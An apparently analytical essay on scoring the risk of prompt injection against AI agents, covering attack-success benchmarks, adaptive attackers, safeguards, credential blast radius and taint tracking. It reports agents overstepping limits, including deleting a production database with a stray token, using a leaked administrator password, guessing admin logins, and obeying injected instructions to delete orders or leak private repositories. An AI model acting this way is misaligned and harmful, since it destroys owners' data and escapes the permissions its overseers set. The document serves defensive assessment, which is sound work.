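Gray Swan now turns the best attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that measures how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Anthropic published results from it in the July 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Opus 5, and from a larger version in the September card for Fable 5.1. The larger version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, up from 1,130 in 28. In late 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publicly compares models on 17 tests, including one for prompt injection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of the tracker's results.

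| Model | Source of the figure | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September benchmark | not given | 9.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tracker | not given | 2.3% |
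| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tracker | not given | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Tracker | not given | 94.3% |

The two rows for Opus 5 describe the same model. Its measured rate doubled on one attempt and more than doubled on 15 between July and September, apparently mainly because the attacks were newer. The conditions also changed slightly, because the September tests sometimes passed requests to an older Claude model. Figures from different versions are therefore poor evidence about which model is safer, and so are comparisons between either version and the tracker.

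Models can differ greatly within one version. The tracker's best model scored 2.3% and its worst 94.3%, and its open-weight models generally did worse than its closed ones. An operator who hosts an open-weight model to keep data in-house may be accepting a much higher takeover rate. Claude models came close behind the two best Gemini models. The Claude models probably include a newer one than the table shows, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

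Even the strongest models are still more vulnerable when they work from a screen. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it worked from a screen, 0.3% when it was coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. The overall rate of 1.0% understates the risk for screen use and overstates it for the other two.

Developers' reports are hard to compare because each company chooses its tests. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 relied on an internal test of connectors (links to outside services), while Anthropic used outside benchmarks and an internal browser test. A shared tracker makes comparison easier, but it also makes the field depend heavily on Gray Swan, which ran the competition, built the benchmark and supplies the automated attacker that Anthropic uses. If Gray Swan's participants overlook some style of attack, none of these figures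 will reflect it.

### Repeated attempts

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and no attempt's result tells us anything about another's, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For Opus 5 in July, $p$ was 0.2%. Over 15 attempts the formula gives $1 - 0.998^{15}$, or 3.0%, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

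The formula's predictions are also too high for other models, often by much more. The Decoder reports the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports those for an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 to operate a computer screen.

| Model | 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
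| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's screen-based tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes came from one scenario, where the takeover rate was about 7.5%. In each of the other 13, the rate was too low to produce a success in 200 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the formula would predict at least one success in about nine of the 14.

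Suppose, as an invented example, that one scenario in 30 has a takeover rate of 6% per attempt and the other 29 can't be broken. The average rate per attempt is then 0.2%. Fifteen attempts break the weak scenario 60% of the time, so the average over all 30 is 2.0%. Both averages match the July results for Opus 5, although many other mixtures would match them too. With 100 attempts, the average rises only to 3.3%, because the other 29 scenarios can't be broken. From the same 0.2%, the formula predicts 18%.

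Whatever the mixture, averaging over unequal scenarios gives a result no higher than putting the average rate into the formula:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \ \le\ 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where $p_i$ is the rate in scenario $i$, $m$ is the number of scenarios and $\bar p$ is their average rate. An assessor can also use this in reverse. The tracker's published figures are for 15 attempts, but an estimate of expected loss needs the rate for one. Solving the formula for $p$ gives about 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon and 17% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and the inequality implies that the true averages are at least roughly that high.

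The average may overstate or understate the risk to a particular agent. If the agent is like the 13 screen scenarios where attacks failed, an attacker could try for a long time without success. If it is like the one where they succeeded, each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of success, and at least one of 15 attempts will succeed about 69% of the time. An operator can't tell from published figures which case applies, so they have to test the agent with its own tools and typical documents.

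### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark contains attacks written in advance, usually against earlier models. Developers can train new models to resist attacks of that style, which improves the score even if the models are no harder to attack in other ways. A real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence in this way, have easily beaten defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

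Anthropic tests for this with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its successes and failures. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results from two versions of Shade, run against the same models on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Opus 5, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. The newer version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate rose from 0.3% with the older version to 19.47% with the newer one.

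Anthropic considers these conditions much more favorable than an attacker would normally get, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it then attacked. It argues that real attackers don't know the details of the agent they are targeting, and that repeated attempts may expose them. This is a fair point about a company's private agent with unusual tools. It is less convincing for a popular coding agent with standard settings, because an attacker can install a copy, rehearse on it unseen and send only the version that works, so the victim's logs would contain a single attempt. 90.93% is therefore too pessimistic as an estimate for ordinary attackers, but an assessor has little reason to treat 2.68% as an upper limit.

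### The model and its safeguards

Most of the figures so far are for models without special protection against injection, which products often add. Anthropic's prompt injection probes inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

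Anthropic tested Opus 5 in a web browser on 129 scenarios, with ten attacks in each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attacks succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. No attacks succeeded with auto mode on. Against the older Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 0.08% with auto mode. Opus 4.8 with auto mode was therefore far safer than Opus 5 without safeguards, and a risk score based only on the model would rank them in the wrong order.

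The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates these results, although the article explains that the zero depends on auto mode. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The sample wasn't random, and the attacks may not have been the ones most likely to succeed. Anthropic says the attacks for the 110 scenarios in its September test were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then run on the newer ones. Nobody had adapted them to get past auto mode.

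It is also uncertain how often the two layers miss the same attacks. If each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But the fake marketing email might get past both for the same reason, since its text and the action it asks for both look like routine office business.

Safeguards vary in quality, so a risk scorer learns little from knowing only that an agent has them. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. In the September coding tests, the probes cut the newer Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Those tests used the probes without auto mode's second layer.

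A safeguard against cyberattacks can make an agent more vulnerable to injection. Anthropic's newer models have a classifier that looks for requests that might help with cyberattacks and can pass them to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding tests with the older Shade, this happened to 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Shade succeeded in 9.77% of the cases that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. In the redirected cases, a customer who had chosen Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would have been relying on a less resistant model, perhaps without knowing it. On Gray Swan's benchmark the switch made no clear difference, so the size of the problem depends on the attack. The relevant takeover rate for a risk score is that of the model that actually answers, with the safeguards that are switched on.

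### From a low rate to a likely event

Even a 0.2% takeover rate can lead to frequent takeovers because agents read so much. If a support agent reads 200 emails a day, or 73,000 a year, and one in a hundred is hostile, it reads 730 hostile emails a year. At 0.2% each, that means about 1.5 expected takeovers a year and, by the repeated-attempts formula, a 77% chance of at least one.

The expected number of takeovers is the number of hostile items multiplied by the average takeover rate, whether or not the attempts are related, but the 77% assumes they are independent. If most of the 730 emails are copies of one message, nearly all may fail or a large share may succeed. The long-run average is still 1.5 takeovers a year, but most years would have few or none and an occasional year would have many. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without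 choosing a target, and how many of those agents would fail together depends partly on whether one attack works across different models.

The assumed share of hostile email matters as much as the takeover rate. If one email in 10,000 is hostile instead of one in 100, the expected number of takeovers falls to about one in 70 years. Most real senders of hostile email are also less skilled than the people who win prizes for such attacks, so benchmark rates may be too high for most hostile email. A determined attacker may still succeed much more often than any benchmark rate.

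To estimate $p$, an assessor can start with the test that is closest to the agent's own use and has the same safeguards, then look for one with a stronger attacker. For a coding agent that runs on Opus 5 with probes, the two versions of Shade give 0.39% and 18.21%. Using the earlier invented figures of ten hostile items a year and a $50,000 loss per takeover, the expected annual loss is $1,950 at the lower rate and $91,050 at the higher one. Both tests use the same model, safeguards and 40 scenarios, so the difference comes entirely from the attacker's skill.

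## What a hijacked agent can do

An agent often has far more access than its job requires. An agent that schedules meetings under an administrator's account can also delete that administrator's files, even if nobody has ever asked it to open any.

### Effective permissions

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) traces an agent's blast radius to its effective permissions: its credentials, file permissions, network routes, tools, and any service that will act on its behalf. A prompt instruction such as "never delete production data" removes none of these permissions, because the database accepts the same credentials whether or not someone has hijacked the agent.

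Jarmak describes a case from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds and had credentials that also gave access to the backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes what is probably the same incident, at a company called PocketOS. The agent ran into a credential problem while working on a test system. It found a token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups, which the agent couldn't reach.

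A list of the agent's configured tools would not have shown that token. According to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment, such as login keys for servers, cloud profiles and tokens for publishing packages. An assessor therefore has to identify every account and key the agent can reach, then work out what each one gives access to. Jarmak also recommends testing the result. The agent's ordinary account should fail when it tries a forbidden write, and an account with extra rights for one task should be able to do that task but not closely related destructive ones.

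### Kinds of access

AIRQ, a scheme for rating whole agents, divides potential impact into six factors, but an assessor can start with what the agent can read, change, run, spend and log in to.

A hijacked agent that can read private data can also leak it if it has any way to send text out. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The agent's single token covered every repository the user could access, so the attack could have exposed the contents of all of them.

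The risk from changes a hijacked agent can make depends mainly on how many people and systems rely on what it can change. A calendar entry affects a few people, while a deployment setting may affect every customer. Jarmak suggests giving the agent a read-only account for ordinary work and a short-lived permission for each write, limited to one named target.

An agent that can run arbitrary commands can do almost anything its account on the machine allows, so its list of named tools is a poor guide to the harm it could cause. A script it runs can read files, open network connections and use saved passwords without calling another tool.

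Financial loss is the easiest harm to limit. If the bank caps an agent's transfers at $2,000 each and allows only five between staff checks, a hijacker can take at most $10,000 before the next check. A cap on transfer size alone achieves little, because the attacker can make more transfers.

Credentials are the hardest part, because each one may lead to others.

### Undoing the damage in time

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is acting must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can meet the first condition but cannot undo the leak of a customer list.

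One scale for tool calls runs from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, which includes anything sent to outsiders and any call to a tool nobody has classified. A call is R1 if the earlier state can be restored exactly, and R2 if it can be restored with a small difference that the owner accepts. In draft grades for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, 62% are at R0 and 21% are at R4, which is over half of the tools that do more than read.

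These grades are rough. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher than it. Many of the differences were about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the deployment as much as on the tool.

Even a successful restoration can do damage. In file tests, restoring a saved copy reversed the agent's edit but also erased work a colleague had done since.

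Speed matters because people usually notice harm after it has happened. ClickHouse, a database system, keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, so an operator has to notice the loss and restore the table within that time. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting provider changed its software to delay deletions, which gives people time to object. An assessor can compare how long an undo stays available with how long the staff usually take to notice and respond.

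An agent can cause harm just by acting too fast. Shi, Du and colleagues discuss an assistant built into the Doubao AI phone in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*. In December 2025, the assistant reportedly tapped the screen so quickly while buying tickets that WeChat and Alipay mistook its users for bots and froze their accounts. The users had asked for the tickets and granted the permission, and no attacker was involved.

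### Weighted reach

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, give a definition that takes chains of credentials into account. They designed it for networks of services in general, but it carries over to agents. Draw each service as a point, and draw an arrow from one to another wherever control of the first yields credentials for the second. Give each service $v$ a weight $w(v)$ for the harm its loss would cause. The blast radius of an agent $a$ is then the total weight of everything the arrows lead to from its credentials:

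$$B(a) = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{Reach}(a)} w(v)$$

Suppose an agent holds a key for a code repository, with a weight of 3. A settings file in the repository contains a key for the deployment service, with a weight of 5. That service can request temporary credentials for the customer database, with a weight of 10. Someone who hijacks the agent can therefore reach all three systems, for an impact of 3 + 5 + 10 = 18. The agent's own settings would suggest an impact of only 3, because they list only the repository.

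Moving the deployment key out of the repository brings the total back to 3. If the agent also had its own key for the database, the total before the move would still be 18, because each service counts once no matter how many routes lead to it. But moving the deployment key would lower the total only to 13.

Taipale and Lainio also calculate an expected impact by multiplying each starting point's blast radius by its chance of compromise and adding the results. In their example, every service has a weight of 1, and two services can each obtain credentials for one other service. Their chances of compromise are 2% and 1%, so the expected impact is 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.06. If a central issuer supplies credentials to every service directly, the expected impact falls to 0.03, although the services and their weights haven't changed.

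The assessor supplies the weights and probabilities, and the map must be accurate. For example, services in supposedly separate zones may all accept tokens from one issuer, so anyone who compromises that issuer can bypass the boundaries between the zones. The total is also an upper bound because it assumes the attacker uses everything within reach, so it will usually exceed $L$, the average loss from one takeover.

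When agents can delegate tasks to each other, a hijacked agent that can't send email may be able to ask one that can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats this as a gap in the usual advice to give each agent the fewest permissions it needs, because permissions that look reasonable for each agent can be dangerous in combination. Its method flags such combinations for review, but a flag doesn't prove that an attacker could carry out every step of the attack.

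### Grading the tools

Drawing the full graph takes work, so many schemes grade tools or resources one at a time. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three tiers. Tools that only read are low risk, with a penalty of 0. Tools that make reversible changes to the user's own material, such as moving a file, are medium risk, with a penalty of 1. Tools whose actions are irreversible, visible to outsiders or able to transfer value are high risk, with a penalty of 4. Borderline tools get the higher tier. Their "weighted attack surface" is the sum of the penalties for the tools the model can currently see.

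The scheme's designers built it to decide which tools to show a model at each step, and the exact penalties matter little for that. They say 4 is the smallest whole-number penalty for a high-risk step that exceeds the penalty for two medium ones, although 3 would also work. The choice matters more when ranking agents. An agent with five medium-risk tools scores 5 and one that can only transfer funds scores 4, but raising the high-risk penalty to 6 reverses their order.

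Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, rates each resource from 0 to 1 on three factors, then takes 40% of its scope (how many people and systems it affects), 40% of its irreversibility and 20% of its sensitivity. Shi, Du and colleagues use much the same three factors but take the highest. Applying both rules to Muruaga's illustrative ratings gives:

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Weighted sum | Highest factor |
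|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Customer record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| External email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.9 |

The production database ranks worst by the weighted sum, but it falls behind the customer record and the external email when only the highest factor counts. Using only the highest factor seems safer for deciding what needs approval, since a leak that affects few people is just as permanent. It is less useful for ranking, because it can't distinguish a resource that is extreme on one factor from one that is extreme on all three.

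### Reading and sending

None of these grades reflects what an agent can do by combining two tools. Suppose two agents can both send email, and one of them can also read the payroll files. Both score 4 under Iyer and Babu's tiers, because being able to read files adds nothing to the score. A hijacker can use either agent to send spam, but can also use the second to steal everyone's salary details by email. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their tiers miss such combinations.

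An assessor can correct for this by counting disclosure of each sensitive source as a separate harm whenever the agent can read the source and has some way to send data out. This doesn't have to be an email tool. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through the address of an image. Which inputs can trigger such a disclosure is a separate question.

Muruaga's system blocks listed combinations of actions while the agent is running. For example, an agent that has read confidential files can't send external email in the same session. On 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, the full list of forbidden pairs blocked every theft. With one pair missing from the list, 39.9% of thefts succeeded. The system is much less effective against attacks that need only one permitted action, which succeeded in 60.4% of the benchmark's other 510 cases. It also doesn't stop an attacker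 from reading files in one session and sending them in the next.

Waghmare and Sufi's software has a similar guard, which raises any sending action to R4 once the session has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs from two benchmarks. The guard would have required approval in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reads from writes. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, but all 11 additional detections depend on treating a web page visit as a possible leak.

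### Narrowing authority at each delegation

Muruaga also proves that delegation need not increase the potential damage. Each session has a budget for harm, and each resource has a fixed cost, the weighted sum in the table. When an agent delegates, software outside the model gives the sub-agent only those resources that both its parent and its own role allow. The sub-agent's budget can't exceed its parent's, and it starts with everything the parent has already spent counted against it. The resources within reach of the agent at position $i$ in the chain are

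$$\text{BR}_i = \{\, r \in R_i : \text{cost}(r) \le \beta_i - s_i \,\}$$

where $R_i$ is the set of permitted resources, $\beta_i$ is the budget and $s_i$ is the amount spent. At each step down the chain, $R_i$ can only shrink, $\beta_i$ can only fall and $s_i$ can only rise. Every resource in $\text{BR}_i$ must therefore also be in $\text{BR}_{i-1}$, so hijacking a sub-agent never gives an attacker more than its parent could reach.

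Muruaga's default cuts the budget to 70% at each step. If a person starts a session with a budget of 1.0, the first agent gets 0.7 and its sub-agent gets 0.49. The first agent can't touch a customer record, which requires 0.72, and the sub-agent can reach only the team document and the calendar entry. After editing the document, the sub-agent has 0.09 left, too little even for the calendar entry. The theorem doesn't require any cut, and without one the potential damage may stay the same at every step.

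The proof assumes that the enforcing software is secure, that costs are consistent and that spending accumulates along the chain. It also covers only one chain at a time. If an agent starts ten sub-agents, they need a shared budget, or together they could exceed a limit that each one stays within. The budget also can't account for a stray token that bypasses the enforcing software, like the one at PocketOS.

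In 99 test chains of two to eight steps, the software behaved as the theory predicts, though Muruaga designed the tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing office, banking, travel and messaging tasks under attack, the whole system reduced the share of user tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and by 13.9 without it.

### The database experiment

In a November 2026 study, Kaya and colleagues measured how far permissions and recovery limit the damage when an agent errs. They built a database for a fictional shop, with live and test areas, and marked every 50th live record as protected. A trial counted as a loss if, after the database's own recovery features had run, protected records were still missing or altered beyond what the task required.

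In one part of the study, a script made 22 typical mistakes on four relational databases, with no model involved. Without backups, most of the mistakes caused permanent loss on every system, including 17 of the 21 that applied to PostgreSQL. With the minimum backup each vendor recommends, none of them did. The test favoured backups, because the researchers took each one just before the mistake, so there was no new work to lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by the mistake remained after the restoration.

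In the other part, small open-weight models worked as agents on nine database systems. Tasks such as freeing disk space or clearing out the test area invited mistakes without mentioning them. Under default settings, the agent usually had administrator rights. Under least privilege, it could generally edit and delete individual records but not drop whole tables. Each percentage below comes from about 432 trials with four models. The last two columns exclude trials in which the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table.

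| Database | Any loss, default | Any loss, least privilege | Original records, default | Original records, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
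| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | no user accounts | about 6% | no user accounts |

Agents destroyed protected records in 14.4% of the default Cassandra trials. Cassandra's loss rate was still zero because it takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the snapshots restored everything. The model mattered about as much as the database, with default loss rates ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across models.

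Least privilege looks effective in the first pair of columns but much less so in the second. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, it mainly stopped agents from dropping the backup copy. It protected original records on Valkey and Kafka, where it removed the commands that had caused most of the losses. Elsewhere, agents could still delete records one statement at a time, and some did so after the database blocked them from emptying the table. The comparison of original records was not planned from the start, and each system had only a dozen distinct tasks, so small differences mean little.

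The researchers had also left an administrator's password in one of the live tables. The password appeared in the agent's results in 106 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, and the agent used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the user had asked for a change to a table's structure that the agent's own account couldn't make. In the 288 trials of the task designed to test for this, the agents never found the password, so they never used it. In 127 of those trials, they tried to guess an administrator login instead, and every guess failed. The graph used for a risk score should therefore include any password the agent can read and everything that password gives access to.

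The study concerns mistakes, so its loss rates are a poor guide to the damage from attacks. An attacker would pick the most damaging command available, whereas these agents did damage by accident. The models were also far weaker than those in most commercial agents. Permissions have the same effect in an attack, though, so if an agent's account may delete records, a hijacker can delete all of them. Some ways of recovering from mistakes may not work after an attack. For example, ClickHouse can't undo a command to drop a table if it includes the word SYNC, which an attacker could add.

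The attack in one task was a support note telling AI assistants to delete every cancelled order. On the four systems that use SQL, agents that read the note obeyed it in 35% to 48% of trials. Least privilege made almost no difference, because it allowed the deletions.

Kaya and colleagues planned to record when protected data appeared in the agent's output but never built that measure, so the study has no figures for data theft. An agent with a read-only account and no passwords left where it could find them could not have destroyed any records in these trials, but a hijacker could use it to copy the whole customer table.

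## Tracing paths from untrusted input to harmful action

Two agents can read the same material and hold the same tools but carry very different risks. Suppose an online shop wants an agent that reads a public inbox and can delete orders. In a combined design, one model reads the emails and calls the deletion tool. In a split design, one model summarises the emails for staff, while another deletes orders when staff request it through a form, and never sees the emails. A stranger could make the combined agent delete orders by sending an email, but would have to fool a member of staff first in the split design.

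The two designs would have identical lists of sources and tools, but they differ in their paths, the routes by which content from an untrusted source can influence a particular harmful action. Finding these paths is part of attack surface analysis, which is much older than AI agents.

### Methods, channels and data

The approach began at Microsoft, where Michael Howard listed the features that attackers often used against Windows, gave each one a weight and added up the weights. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced Howard's list with a definition that covers any software. It counts methods (functions that take in data from outside or send it out), channels (connections such as network sockets) and data items (such as files that an attacker can write and the system later reads).

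Each of these adds its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, a channel's on its protocol and a data item's on its type. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. The result is three totals:

$$\left\langle \sum_{m} \frac{d_m}{e_m},\ \ \sum_{c} \frac{d_c}{e_c},\ \ \sum_{i} \frac{d_i}{e_i} \right\rangle$$

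where $m$ runs over the methods, $c$ over the channels and $i$ over the data items, $d$ is damage potential and $e$ is effort. With invented values, a method that runs with administrator rights (5) and that anyone can call (1) adds 5 to the first total. If only administrators can call it (5), it adds 1.

The formula leaves out the chance that a method has a flaw. Manadhata and Wing assume every method has one, because somebody may discover it later. They describe the totals as a ratio scale, on which 10 would be twice as much as 5, but accept that the choice of numbers is subjective. The totals therefore have the same weakness as other scores built from numbered grades. Manadhata and Wing use them only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program, so the metric was not meant to rank a coding agent against an invoice agent.

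Much of this carries over to agents. Effort roughly corresponds to reachability, and damage potential roughly corresponds to potential impact. A file that an attacker writes and the system later reads works much like an email with hidden instructions. The assumption that every method has a flaw also suits language models, since attackers have found ways to take over even the most resistant ones.

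Scoring each resource separately fails for agents because any text in the prompt may influence any tool call. In an ordinary program, the code determines what an input can affect. A function that reads a delivery address can't issue a refund unless a programmer connected the two or left a flaw that connects them.

For the shop's combined agent, reading the inbox does little damage and takes little effort, so its ratio of damage to effort is 1/1 = 1. The deletion tool can do great damage, but only the agent's account can call it, so its ratio is 5/5 = 1. The total is only 2. But a stranger can cause a deletion by sending an email, and the ratio for that path is 5/1 = 5. An agent's score should therefore divide the damage of the actions a source can influence by the effort of using that source.

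### Mapping an agent's paths

An assessor starts with the graded lists of sources and harmful actions. The actions should include combinations, such as reading customer records and then sending them out. For each source and action, the assessor checks whether text from the source can be in the prompt when the model chooses the action or fills in its details. The text may arrive directly, or it may come through the agent's memory or another agent's summary. If the text can be in the prompt at that point, there is a path unless a control blocks it.

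Suppose the combined agent reads three sources, has no email or web tool, and writes notes that staff see as plain text. It then can't leak data through an image URL the way Copilot did.

| Source | Least trusted writer | Delete orders | Send customer records out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inbox | Anyone | Path | No path |
| Delivery notes in order records | Any customer | Path | No path |
| Refund rules on the staff wiki | Any employee | Path | No path |

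The three rows have the same result because one model reads all three sources in one prompt. The map for most single-model agents looks like this, with every source connected to every harmful tool. It becomes more informative once the operator adds controls. If the shop's software deletes an order only after the customer has logged in and confirmed, the email can still make the model request a deletion, but the path ends at that request.

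Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun draw such paths as a graph. They label each link with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs, and mark the links that a defence could cut. An assessor who considers only data theft will miss other goals their survey lists, such as making payments, running up the owner's computing bill or planting instructions in the agent's memory for later.

### Why taint tracking breaks at the model

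Drawing the map by hand is slow for a large system. For ordinary software, developers can use taint tracking, which marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through the program. When the program copies a tainted value or combines it with another, the result becomes tainted too. The tracker alerts the developer if tainted data reaches a sink, a dangerous operation such as running a command.

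The tracker follows data through a function by analyzing its code to see which inputs affect the output. A language model has no such code to analyze. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, point out that the established tools CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's reply as tainted, so they miss every path that runs through a reply. Marking every reply as tainted would instead raise many false alarms.

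Looking for copied text doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an attacker emails the combined agent that all orders above $500 are left over from a test and need to be deleted. The agent looks up the orders and calls the deletion tool with order number 4417. That number came from the database and the call contains no words from the email, but the agent would not have made the call without the email.

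### Estimating influence at one model call

Xu and colleagues use "reachability" to mean whether data can get from one point in a program to another, not who can contact an agent. Their system, PRISM, estimates influence one model call at a time. Developers usually write prompts as templates with gaps that the program fills with values such as a user's question or a web page. PRISM compares the text in each gap with the model's output and picks from 25 labels for the relationship, such as a paraphrase, a yes-or-no decision or a shell command. Three models choose labels, and a label counts if at least two agree.

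Four of the labels mean the text had no effect, for example because the model ignored or refused it. If a gap has only these labels, PRISM rules out the path. Otherwise, another model reads the program's code and judges whether the output can reach the dangerous operation.

In 8,119 cases from open-source Python programs, only 7% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Hand-drawn maps usually assume that anything the model reads may influence what it produces, and these results suggest that assumption is close to the truth. But an input that affects the output does not always lead to a dangerous operation. The researchers tested PRISM on 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous operation, taken from 62 files, and human reviewers judged that 110 of the pairs were real paths.

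In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of real paths found, and F1 is an average of the two (their harmonic mean). Xu and colleagues tried four models for the last two methods, and the table shows each method's best F1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every reply as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model about the whole path | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
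| PRISM | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The labels only remove alarms, so they can't explain PRISM's high recall. The gain in recall over asking a model about the whole path must come from asking the model a narrower question about the code. The exact figures are uncertain, because the table implies 7 missed paths and about 39 false alarms, while Xu and colleagues count 17 of each in their error analysis.

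PRISM labels the effect of ordinary inputs, which is a more serious limitation for security. A model may ignore a customer's name in a field but follow instructions that an attacker puts there. Four of the 30 pairs whose input was labeled "ignored" were real paths.

PRISM also correctly classified six OpenClaw flaws, both before and after each fix. The sample was only 12 cases because those six were the only closed prompt-injection flaws that the researchers could still reproduce on two recent models. They haven't tested PRISM on chains of model calls, which are how agents work.

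The form of the output was a good guide to danger. Of the 61 pairs where the model was writing code, 52 were real paths, compared with none of the 11 where it was summarising text. An assessor with little time should start with the places where a model writes code or commands.

### Finding influence in an agent's logs

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines whole runs after they finish. NeuroTaint looks for three kinds of influence: content that ends up in an action, perhaps reworded; content that changes which action the agent takes; and content that the agent stores in memory and uses in a later session. To catch the last kind, it saves a record of where each stored item came from and restores that record when the agent retrieves the item.

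When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint first checks the action's details against the untrusted text the agent had read, looking for a unique marker it had added to that text, then for shared strings, then for similar meaning. If it finds no match, it gives a model two versions of the agent's history, one with the untrusted text and one with a neutral replacement such as "No relevant information found". The model predicts whether the agent would have taken the same action without the untrusted text. This check could catch the deletion of order 4417, but it relies on one model's prediction of what another would have done.

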